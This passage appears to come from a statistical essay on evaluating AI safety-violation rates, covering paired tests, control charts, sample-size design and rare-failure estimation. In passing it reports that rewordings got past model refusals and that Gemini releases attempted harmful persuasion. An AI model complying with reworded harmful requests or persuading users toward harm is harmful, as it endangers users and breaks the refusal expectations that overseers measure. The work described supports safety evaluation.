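A real update will usually fall somewhere between leaving every risk unchanged and reshuffling them all. Let c be the correlation, across prompts, between the old and new violation probabilities. When the rate and its variance between prompts stay the same,

λ² = (1 − ρ) + mρ(1 − c)

where m is the number of samples per prompt. In the invented test, c is roughly the share of risky prompts that stay risky.

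| Correlation c | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.98 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0 | 62% |

The naive test has its nominal error rate only when c equals 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of samples per prompt. With 50 samples per prompt, that value is 0.98. If one in ten risky prompts becomes safe and an equal number of safe prompts become risky, the false-alarm rate more than triples.

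Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, provides some evidence on how far risks move. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their quantized copies. In one test, each model continued a reply whose first eight tokens already complied with a harmful request. An 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B got a different label from the original on 9.6% of prompts, although its harmful rate rose by only 0.7 points from 18.0%. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the two sets of outcomes. If the invented test had that correlation, the naive test would raise a false alarm 39% of the time.

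Kaya's test probably exaggerates the movement. Many of the forced replies were close calls, and greedy decoding turns a tiny change in a close call into a completely different reply. With ordinary sampling, the same change would shift a prompt's violation probability only slightly. But 8-bit copying changes a model much less than retraining does.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found similar churn in quantized reward models, which score replies during training. With one quantization method, the share of changed decisions ranged from 6.83% for the smallest model to 1.21% for the largest. Accuracy barely changed in several of the settings with the most churn. Decisions changed much more often on adversarial comparisons than on easy ones, so churn may be especially common on safety prompts.

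### These prompts or all prompts

Whether an alarm after a reshuffling update is false depends on whether the laboratory wants to know the violation rate on its own prompts or in the population. Suppose 10 of its 500 prompts were risky before the update and 13 are risky after it. The rate on those 500 prompts has risen from 0.60% to 0.78%, and the laboratory could confirm this by sampling them more, but the rate in the population is still 0.6%.

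The table gives the standard error of the change for each purpose, in percentage points.

| Situation | Binomial formula | Correct for the tested prompts | Correct for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts | 0.069 | does not apply | 0.27 |
| Same prompts, same risks | 0.069 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Same prompts, reshuffled risks | 0.069 | 0.058 | 0.27 |

The binomial formula gives the wrong uncertainty in every row. It overstates the uncertainty for a fixed prompt set, as it did for a single rate, and can understate it for the population of prompts by a factor of four.

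For a fixed set, the tester adds up the sampling variance of each prompt under each version:

SE_fixed = (1/K) × √( Σ [ȳ_old,i(1 − ȳ_old,i) + ȳ_new,i(1 − ȳ_new,i)] / (m − 1) )

where K is the number of prompts and ȳ is a prompt's observed violation rate. A fixed set is the right target when the prompts matter in themselves, such as a list of requests that every release must refuse. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, by Wang, compares this to a driving test whose questions are published in advance, and argues that most tests instead aim to measure an underlying ability. A claim that a new model is safer than the old one is also a claim about prompts outside the test.

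On 200 development prompts, Kaya found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than its original, while a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied more often by a similar amount. When he tested them on 400 held-out prompts, Llama's drop remained, at 10.3 points, but Qwen's rise was only 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Some shrinkage is expected when a researcher follows up the largest effects from a first look.

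### Paired differences

When both versions answer the same prompts, the tester can subtract the old observed rate from the new one for each prompt and treat the K differences as the data. If d_i is the difference for prompt i and d̄ is the average, then

SE_paired = √( Σ (d_i − d̄)² / (K(K − 1)) )

This applies the earlier formula for prompt averages to changes instead of rates. It estimates the change across the population of prompts. The tester doesn't have to assume how far each prompt's risk moved, because if some risks rose and others fell, the spread of the differences reflects that. If the prompts come in families, the tester clusters the differences by family, as Miller does.

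The gain from pairing comes from a covariance:

Var(d̄) = Var(p̂_new) + Var(p̂_old) − 2 Cov(p̂_new, p̂_old)

The two versions generate their replies separately, so the covariance comes entirely from the same prompts being risky under both. In the invented test, when the risks are unchanged, the observed prompt rates under the two versions have a correlation of 0.95, and pairing cuts the standard error from 0.27 to 0.058 points. When the risks are reshuffled, the covariance is zero on average, so pairing doesn't help.

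For the laboratory whose risky prompts went from 10 to 13, the paired standard error would be about 0.29 points. The rise of 0.18 points is well within sampling error for the population of prompts, even though it is nearly three standard errors for the fixed set.

Miller illustrates the gain from pairing with two models whose question scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each score has a variance of 1/12, so the unpaired difference has a variance of 1/6 per question. The covariance is 1/24, so by his formula pairing reduces the variance by half, to 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12. However, he states that it reduces the variance by a third, to 1/9.

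Pairing gave gains of this size or larger in Kaya's safety data. On the 400 held-out jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The standard error of the difference is 3.4 points if these are treated as separate samples and 2.0 points if they are paired, so pairing reduced the variance by about two thirds. In the forced-start test, where Qwen2.5-3B's harmful rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% with 4-bit weights, pairing reduced the variance by almost half. Both comparisons used one reply per prompt.

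### Randomness from replies and from questions

Wang measured how much testers gain from pairing and from averaging repeated answers. He calls variation within questions "prediction noise" and variation between questions "data noise". The table shows his approximate figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when models solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
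|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6% | 12% |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing removes much of the data noise and averaging removes the prediction noise, so using only one leaves the other kind of noise in place.

In most of Wang's paired comparisons, prediction noise was larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems with about 1,000 answers each, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. It was about six times as large for two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. For those runs, averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the total standard error to about 24% of its single-answer value. With pairing, the comparison of the two runs had a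 z of 1.7, and averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

These ratios describe tests with one answer per question. In the invented test with reshuffled risks, prediction noise would also have a larger variance than data noise if each prompt were sampled once (0.0084 against 0.0035). With 50 samples per prompt, its variance falls to about a twentieth of that of the data noise, so more samples would barely reduce the total. The balance also shifted with temperature on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

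Wang also suggests a rule of thumb for reading other people's results: with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. This fits a beta distribution with α + β = 1, which implies an intraclass correlation of 0.5. With the invented test's correlation of 0.296 and unchanged risks, the paired standard error would be 19% larger than the rule predicts. All of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, so nobody has checked the rule on violations. He also leaves out Miller's correction for related questions.

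Sampling noise inflates the observed spread of the differences, as it inflates estimates of the intraclass correlation. With five answers per question on MATH500, Wang's uncorrected estimate of the paired data variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### Sign-flip tests

With one sample per prompt, the exact McNemar test avoids the normal approximation. The tester counts the prompts that changed from clean to violation and those that changed from violation to clean, and ignores prompts with the same result under both versions. If the update made no overall difference, each changed prompt is equally likely to have gone either way, so the test is the same as checking whether a coin is fair.

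*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used this test to check whether more efficient ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. On 25,282 test items, storing part of Llama-3.1-8B's working memory in 8 bits turned 1,241 right answers wrong and 1,042 wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, but the drop was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.00002). The number of changed answers alone is not evidence of harm, because rerunning the same model, or running it with different software or hardware, changed the marks on 1.3% to 2.8% of items with no significant loss of accuracy.

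The McNemar test fails if the tester counts repeated samples as separate items. Kübler and colleagues point out that repeating identical results can make the p-value arbitrarily small without adding any information. Suppose one prompt never produces a violation under the old version and always does under the new one. If the tester pairs 50 samples from each version, the pairs count as 50 changes in the same direction, and the two-sided p-value is about 2 in a quadrillion. The correct p-value is 1, because only one prompt has changed.

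The remedy is to average each prompt's samples and apply a sign-flip permutation test to the differences. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the following version for paired results from clusters:

1. Calculate the average difference d̄.
2. Give each cluster's difference a random plus or minus sign and calculate the average again.
3. Repeat step 2 B times (10,000 in that study) and count how many of these averages are at least as far from zero as d̄.
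4. Add 1 to the count and divide by B + 1 to get the two-sided p-value.

Adding 1 prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of random draws could justify.

Flipping signs makes sense when the old and new versions are interchangeable, because swapping their labels on any prompt then gives an equally likely result. The versions are interchangeable in the invented test whether the risks stay the same or get reshuffled, so the test keeps its 5% error rate in both cases. They are not exactly interchangeable if an update slightly improves many prompts and badly worsens a few, because the differences are then lopsided even when their average is zero.

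Only prompts with a non-zero difference contribute to the test. With k such prompts, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^k, apart from the randomness of the draws. The p-value can therefore fall below 5% only if at least six prompts have a non-zero difference, however many prompts are tested.

To answer the question about the fixed set, the tester uses a different shuffle, randomly assigning 50 of each prompt's 100 samples to each version and recalculating the difference. This tests whether every tested prompt has kept its violation probability. After a reshuffling update, the test will usually detect a change, and that result will be correct for those prompts.

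### Changes that depend on one or two prompts

Suppose the laboratory reuses its prompts and its violation count rises from 150 to 200, which again raises the rate from 0.6% to 0.8%. The 50 extra violations could come from one prompt or from several. To keep the arithmetic simple, all other prompts in the table have the same counts as before.

| Source of the 50 extra violations | Naive p-value | Paired standard error (points) | Paired normal p-value | Sign-flip p-value | Change without the most influential prompt |
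|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 50 more | 0.007 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 prompts, 10 more each | 0.007 | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.06 | +0.16 |
| 10 prompts, 5 more each | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.002 | +0.18 |

The naive test can't distinguish between these. The row with five prompts shows that the normal approximation overstates statistical significance when few prompts change.

The last column applies the leave-one-out check to the change between versions. If the result disappears or changes sign when one prompt is removed, the laboratory should report that prompt instead of claiming a general shift. It should also read the replies to that prompt, in case the judge scored them wrongly.

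Another quick check is to count the prompts on which violations rose and those on which they fell. In Kaya's comparison on held-out jailbreaks, 54 prompts changed from compliance to refusal and 13 changed the other way, so no single prompt could be responsible for the result. A tester with repeated samples should set a minimum size for a rise or fall, because many risky prompts will show small differences in violation count by chance.

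To find out which prompts changed, the tester can compare the two versions on each prompt with Fisher's exact test. A previously clean prompt needs 6 violations in 50 samples to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05. But 500 tests can produce several false alarms, so the tester needs a stricter threshold, such as 0.05 divided by 500, or 0.0001. A clean prompt then needs 13 violations in 50 samples, which a prompt whose violation probability rises from zero to 0.3 would reach about 78% of the time. Holm's method, which Kaya used within each group of his tests, relaxes the threshold slightly after each significant result and still limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%.

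The same approach works for policy areas. Kübler and colleagues' max-drop test finds the task with the largest standardised decline, then simulates how large the worst decline across all tasks would be by chance. For one 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, pooling all the items gave a p-value of 0.21, while the max-drop test gave 0.014. The largest standardised decline was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where 17 answers got worse and 4 got better. A tester who runs several tests and reports a change if any of them is significant also has to account for the added risk of a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues combine three tests at the 5% level, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%.

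### A series of weeks or releases

Many organisations track a rate over time with a control chart, which plots each period's result between two limits and signals when a result falls outside them. For a proportion, the standard p-chart sets the limits at three binomial standard errors:

p̄ ± 3√( p̄(1 − p̄)/n )

If the binomial model is correct, about one stable period in 370 falls outside the control limits. Suppose the laboratory tests an unchanged model every week on 500 fresh prompts with 50 samples each. The binomial limits would be 0.45% and 0.75%, but the true standard error is 3.94 times the binomial one, so about 45% of weekly rates would fall outside them, wrongly suggesting a change.

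Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, describes the same problem in factories, where binomial limits "hug" the average while the data points scatter widely. His solution is to measure the extra variation. For each period, the tester calculates how many binomial standard errors the result lies from the average:

z_i = (p_i − p̄)/σ_i, where σ_i = √( p̄(1 − p̄)/n_i )

The tester then averages the absolute differences between successive z values and divides by 1.128, which is the average absolute difference between two independent standard normal values. The result, σ_z, estimates the standard deviation of z, and the new limits are

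p̄ ± 3σ_iσ_z

This is Laney's p′ chart (pronounced "p prime"). If the data really are binomial, σ_z is close to 1 and the limits hardly change.

The textbook chapter *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives 20 weeks of data on emergency patients in England's National Health Service. On average, 95.3% were seen within four hours. With about 280,000 attendances a week, the binomial limits are roughly 95.2% and 95.4%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. A σ_z of about 10.6 widens the limits to about 94.0% and 96.6%, which contain every week. If each week is a cluster, an intraclass correlation of only about 0.0004 is enough to produce this much extra variation. A developer who monitors millions of real conversations could therefore get constant false signals from very slight clustering.

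Correcting for overdispersion also matters when comparing many units at once. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* examined results from 41 hospitals. Several stood out before the correction, but after correcting for an estimated overdispersion of 4.39, only one triggered an alert for poor results and one stood out as better than expected.

For the laboratory's weekly test, σ_z would be about 3.9 and the limits about 0.02% and 1.18%. The chart would now rarely raise a false alarm, but it would miss most real changes. Even a week with only one risky prompt and a rate of 0.06% would stay inside the limits.

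If the laboratory reused the same panel of prompts every week, σ_z would be about 0.84, and Laney's chart would have narrower limits than a binomial chart. But these limits reflect only week-to-week variation in one unchanged model. If the next release redistributed the violation risks among prompts but left the population rate at 0.6%, its result would fall outside the limits about 65% of the time. To judge whether a release has changed the population rate, the laboratory needs to know how much the panel's results vary between releases, and a handful of releases gives only a very rough estimate of σ_z.

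Some changes between releases are too large for clustering or overdispersion to affect the conclusion. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often three successive releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade users on harmful topics. In categories such as committing physical violence, the attempt rate fell by about 50 percentage points in the latest release.

### What an unchanging panel misses

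A fixed panel of prompts makes releases easy to compare. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors. Their analysis included random effects for prompts and for the people who rated the replies. Each prompt containing an image had an equivalent text-only version, so the natural clusters are the 363 pairs. They caution that a fixed set of prompts may not reflect the full range of attacks that models face in practice.

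The panel also becomes less representative as the developer learns from it. Suppose the developer finds the panel's ten risky prompts and trains the next version to refuse them, but the training has no effect on any other prompt. The panel's violation rate falls from 0.6% to zero. Ten prompts improve and none get worse, so the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.002. The population rate is still practically 0.6%. Pairing can't correct for this, because the paired analysis assumes that the tested prompts change in the same way as the untested ones.

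Testing only one wording of each request also misses failures. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), two OpenAI models refused the great majority of slightly reworded requests, but for about a third of the original requests, at least one rewording got past the refusal. A new version could be weak against different rewordings than the old one, and a panel with one wording per request would usually miss that change.

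Survey statisticians often use a rotating panel, which keeps some units from the previous round and replaces the rest. A laboratory that did this could compare releases precisely on the retained prompts and use the new ones to check whether the violation rate is similar outside the panel. The tests would still need to account for clustering. In simulations reported in *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020), tests that ignored the clusters had false-alarm rates between 9% and 14% at a nominal 5% level, while permutation tests that respected them had rates of about 5%. The laboratory must also keep the new prompts out of training until it has tested the model on them, or they will be no more representative than the old ones.

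## Choosing the number of prompts and samples

Suppose the laboratory can draw at most 25,000 samples. It could take 50 from each of 500 prompts, as in the invented test, or spread them over more prompts. The within-prompt part of the variance depends only on the total number of samples, so that part alone gives a standard error of 0.041 percentage points however the samples are split. The between-prompt part shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

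| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Standard error from the choice of prompts (points) | Total standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.188 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.059 | 0.072 |
| 25,000 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.049 |

To reach 0.049 points with 50 samples per prompt, the laboratory would need about 7,700 prompts and 387,000 samples. If new prompts cost nothing, taking one sample from each is the best way to estimate the rate. Tests of model judges involve a similar trade-off. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) notes that more items reduce the variation between items, while one part of the judge's noise stays the same no matter how the tester divides a fixed number of calls.

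### When new prompts cost money

Somebody has to write each new prompt, check it and perhaps translate it. Let c_p be the cost of adding a prompt and c_s the cost of one sample, including the judge's work. A test with K prompts and m samples per prompt then costs K(c_p + mc_s). Multiplying this cost by the variance removes K:

p(1 − p) × ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/m ) × ( c_p + mc_s )

The best m makes this product as small as possible. Once the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on m: ρmc_s, which grows with m, and (1 − ρ)c_p/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

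m = √( (c_p/c_s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If a new prompt costs as much as 100 samples and ρ is 0.296, m is √(100 × 2.38), or about 15. At these prices, the original design of 500 prompts with 50 samples each would cost as much as 75,000 samples. The same budget could cover any of the other designs below.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 743 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 714 | 0.19 |
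| 15 | 652 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.19 |
| 150 | 300 | 0.24 |

A rough guess at ρ is good enough, because any number of samples per prompt from 5 to 50 gives a standard error within about 9% of the smallest. The formula gives 40 samples for a correlation of 0.06 and 8 for a correlation of 0.63, the two ends of the range that Feng and colleagues' fits implied.

The cost ratio can vary much more than the correlation. Broadwater estimates that 50 samples from each of 225 prompts would cost about $0.95 with small models, including the judge. At that price, a prompt that takes $1 of someone's time to write costs as much as 12,000 samples, and the best m rises to about 170. If an AI agent costs $1 per run and each task costs $10 to write, the best m falls to about 5.

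A language model can write many prompts with little effort, but the formula assumes that each new prompt is an independent draw from the population. A thousand variations on 20 requests are closer to 20 independent prompts than to a thousand. If a laboratory cares only about a fixed set of prompts, the number of prompts is already set, and its standard error depends only on how many samples it takes from them.

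### How much repetition helps

In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling more answers per question can cut the variance by at most two thirds. Sampling four answers per question halves it, while using four times as many questions would cut it by three quarters.

Repetition is more useful when a test has a limited number of questions. In another of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. These figures use his value of 1/9 for the variance of the paired differences. His formula gives 1/12, which would make them about 12.9 and 6.8.

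Miller also suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, a number based on detecting a difference of three percentage points. A violation rate of 0.6% can't fall by three percentage points, so a safety test needs its own calculation of how many questions to include.

### Prompts needed to detect a doubling

Suppose the laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 0.6% to 1.2%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of prompts it needs is

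K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the change, 0.006, and V is the variance that one prompt contributes to the measured difference. To calculate V, the laboratory must assume how the rate doubles. Suppose the share of risky prompts rises from 2% to 4%, and each risky prompt still produces a violation in 30% of samples.

With 50 samples per prompt, one prompt's observed rate has a variance of 0.00185 under the old version and 0.00362 under the new one. If each version gets its own prompts, V is the sum of the two variances, 0.00547, and K is about 1,200 prompts per version, or 2,400 in total.

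If both versions answer the same prompts, V falls by twice the covariance between their per-prompt violation probabilities. Suppose every risky prompt stays risky and another 2% of prompts become risky. The correlation between the two versions' probabilities is then 0.70, V is 0.00202, and 440 prompts are enough.

| Design | Correlation between versions | Prompts per version, 50 samples each | Prompts per version, 1 sample each |
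|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts for each version | 0 | 1,200 | 3,900 |
| Same prompts | 0 | 1,200 | 3,900 |
| Same prompts | 0.5 | 650 | 3,300 |
| Same prompts | 0.70 | 440 | 3,100 |

Pairing helps much less with one sample per prompt, because most of the variance then comes from the randomness of the replies, which pairing can't remove. But taking one sample per prompt requires far fewer samples in total. With fresh prompts, 3,900 samples per version work as well as 60,000 samples from 1,200 prompts.

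The binomial formula also gives a requirement of 3,900 samples, but it treats 3,900 prompts sampled once the same as 78 prompts sampled 50 times each. A set of 78 prompts would contain one or two risky prompts before the update and about three after it, far too few to show a doubling. With the laboratory's usual 500 prompts and 50 samples per prompt, the chance of detecting the change is about 44% with fresh prompts and 85% with reused ones.

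A high correlation between versions doesn't always reduce the number of prompts much further. If the same 2% of prompts stay risky and their violation probability doubles to 0.6, the correlation is 1, but the laboratory still needs about 420 prompts. In both scenarios, the whole change comes from 2% of prompts, so a test of 440 contains only about nine that changed. The normal approximation behind these numbers is rough with so few changed prompts, so a laboratory planning an expensive test should check the numbers by simulation.

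### What only repeated samples can show

For a given total number of samples, taking one per prompt gives the most precise estimate of the violation rate, but it cannot measure clustering. Suppose every prompt in one population produces a violation 0.6% of the time, while in another population 0.6% of prompts always produce one and the rest never do. Sampling once from each of 25,000 prompts would yield about 150 violations in either population, and no analysis of those results could tell the two apart. A user who tried each prompt 100 times would get at least one violation on about 45% of prompts in the first population but only 0.6% in the second.

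For a prompt with violation probability p_i, it takes about 3/p_i samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. This is the rule of three solved for the sample size. If the violation probability is 1 in 1,000, that means about 3,000 samples, and a set of only 50 would contain no violations 95% of the time.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared the two goals on 5,694 prompts. The study took five samples per prompt from two small models at temperature 0.2, then 150 new samples.

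| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 samples per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 samples per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |

Drawing thirty times as many samples barely changed the rates but doubled the number of failing prompts for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma. Some of the additional failing prompts may be judging errors, since one of the researchers agreed with the judge's labels on only 80% of 200 responses. The researchers also counted a missing refusal as a failure.

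A beta-binomial model matched to Qwen's five-sample results has a correlation of about 0.63. It predicts about 1,460 failing prompts after 150 samples, fairly close to the observed 1,554. For Gemma, the same calculation predicts about 210 failing prompts, compared with the observed 290, so five samples per prompt missed many of the prompts that rarely fail. The correlation explains why the rates barely moved. If Qwen's prompts were independent draws from a larger population, the extra samples would reduce the standard error of its failure rate only from 0.29 to 0.28 points.

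This also explains why Broadwater advises that little is gained beyond 20 to 50 samples per prompt, while Angell and colleagues were still finding new failing requests as they approached 10,000. Broadwater was estimating the average failure rate of his prompts, which depends mostly on prompts that fail often. Angell and colleagues were counting requests that can fail at all, and most of those fail rarely. A laboratory that only wants a violation rate can stop early, but it needs more samples per prompt if it expects attackers to retry or has to find every weak prompt on a short list of dangerous requests.

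Angell and colleagues also used accurate per-prompt estimates to forecast the highest violation probability among the prompts a model would receive after release. If a share F of prompts have a violation probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts reaches it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests, and the forecasts matched the other 70% well. But they split the rewrites at random, so most requests had rewrites in both parts. Forecasts for new requests would probably be less accurate.

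### Repeating a random subset of prompts

A tester can also sample every prompt once and repeat only some of them. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies this design for a fixed set of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. The goal is to estimate the average result of all 4,400 runs with a limit of 1,100. The tester picks 220 tasks at random before seeing any results, runs those twice, and runs the rest once.

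If all five runs of each task agree, one run per task gives the exact score. But the tester can't tell from one run per task that they agree, because tasks with mixed results could produce the same data. The 220 repeats show how often two runs of the same task disagree. When few pairs disagree, the unobserved runs can't change the score much, so the interval can be narrower. On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this design gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations than 1,100 runs drawn at random from the 4,400. The median reduction was 30.6%.

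These intervals apply only to the 880 tasks. Random repeats are also less informative when violations are rare. In the invented population, 220 random repeats would cover only about four risky prompts.

### Screening first, then sampling deeply

A two-stage design takes more samples from suspicious prompts. Suppose the laboratory first takes five samples from each of 5,000 prompts. About 100 of the prompts are risky, and about 83 of those produce at least one violation. The laboratory then takes 50 more samples from each of the 83. Pooling both stages gives about 1,400 violations in 29,150 samples, a rate of 4.8%. This is eight times the true rate because the second stage sampled only prompts that had already produced a violation.

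Averaging within each prompt first removes most of this bias, but the estimate is still too low, at about 0.51%. After five samples, the 83 flagged prompts have an average observed rate of 36%, which offsets the 17 risky prompts that have an observed rate of zero. The extra samples lower the 36% towards the true 30%, while the 17 stay at zero.

To correct the estimate fully, the laboratory can reweight:

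1. Take 50 new samples from every flagged prompt and from a random tenth of the clean ones.
2. Calculate each prompt's violation rate from the new samples only.
3. Count each clean prompt ten times, because it stands for ten, and each flagged prompt once.
4. Add up the weighted rates and divide by 5,000.

This estimate is right on average, but its standard error is about 0.097 points, compared with 0.072 for the plain average of the first five samples. The error is larger because the random tenth contains only one or two of the risky prompts that the screening missed, and each counts ten times. The laboratory should therefore keep the first-stage average as its estimate of the overall rate, and use the second stage to find risky prompts and measure how often they produce violations.

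Other adaptive designs have a similar weakness. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a pilot with a few samples per question, then more samples in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation (Neyman allocation). A prompt with no violations in the pilot has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it gets no more samples, even if it is one of the 17. Giving every prompt a minimum number of new samples would avoid this.

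*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) chooses each new sample based on the results so far. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, its greedy rule had sampled only 51% of the prompts after an average of two samples per prompt. Until the rule samples a prompt, that prompt's contribution to the estimate comes entirely from the prior.

The text of a prompt can also help with screening. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of their prompts and used it to rank the ones that had not failed in five samples. Of Qwen's 4,923 such prompts, 16.0% failed at least once in the 150-sample run, compared with 40.8% of the tenth that the classifier ranked riskiest. For Gemma, the figures were 3.8% and 7.1%. For Qwen, a much simpler method that ranked prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well as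 the classifier.

About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top-ranked tenth of prompts, so a low-ranked prompt isn't necessarily safe. Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating the failure rate among selected prompts as the rate for the whole population. Reweighting can't correct the estimate if the tester samples only the top tenth, because the other prompts have no chance of being selected.

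### Estimating very small probabilities

Even for a single prompt, direct sampling requires many samples when violations are rare. A standard error of about a third of the estimate requires roughly ten violations, which means 100,000 samples at a probability of 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling needs far fewer because it draws replies from an altered model that violates more often, then weights each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. Using this method, Angell and colleagues matched their direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

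The comparison is weakest for the smallest probabilities. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gives about one violation in 10,000 direct samples, and the researchers left out prompts that gave none. Their method also requires the model's weights, so an outside tester with only ordinary access to a commercial model can't use it.

Newer methods have similar requirements. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled samples, but its method needs the model from both before and after its safety training. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and shifts effort towards unfinished replies that look likely to end in a violation. It identifies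 these replies from the model's internal activity, which outside testers usually can't see.

These methods reduce only the error from randomness in the replies. Even if the laboratory knew the exact violation probability of each of its 500 prompts, the standard error for the population would still be 0.188 points.

### How many wordings of each request

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for choosing the number of prompt variants. The tester runs a fairly cheap reference model on 100 random variations of the whole test, with changes such as new instructions or a different order of answers. The tester then uses the smallest number for which at least 95% of random subsets of that size have an average within one percentage point of the average over all 100. The subsets must also match the variance between the 100 variations equally well.

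The number of variations needed differed between models and tests, so no single number suits every evaluation. The small Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many variations as the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that a tester can use a cheap model to choose the number.

The tests in that study scored correct answers, and their margin of one percentage point is larger than the laboratory's violation rate. A margin of 0.1 points would take roughly 100 times as many variations. The procedure can also underestimate the number of variations needed when that number is large, because the subsets come from the same 100 runs as the average they have to match. The difference between a subset's average and the full average shrinks to zero as the subset approaches all 100 runs.

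For harmful requests, the design effect gives a more direct answer. Suppose, as in the earlier paraphrase example, that replies to the same wording have a correlation of 0.3 and replies to different wordings of one request have a correlation of 0.15. The laboratory can divide 50 replies per request among different wordings in several ways.

| Wordings per request | Replies per wording | Design effect |
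|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 15.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 1 | 8.4 |

Five wordings per request give most of the variance reduction that adding wordings can achieve. Going from five to fifty lowers the variance by only another 14%, while doubling the number of requests would halve it.
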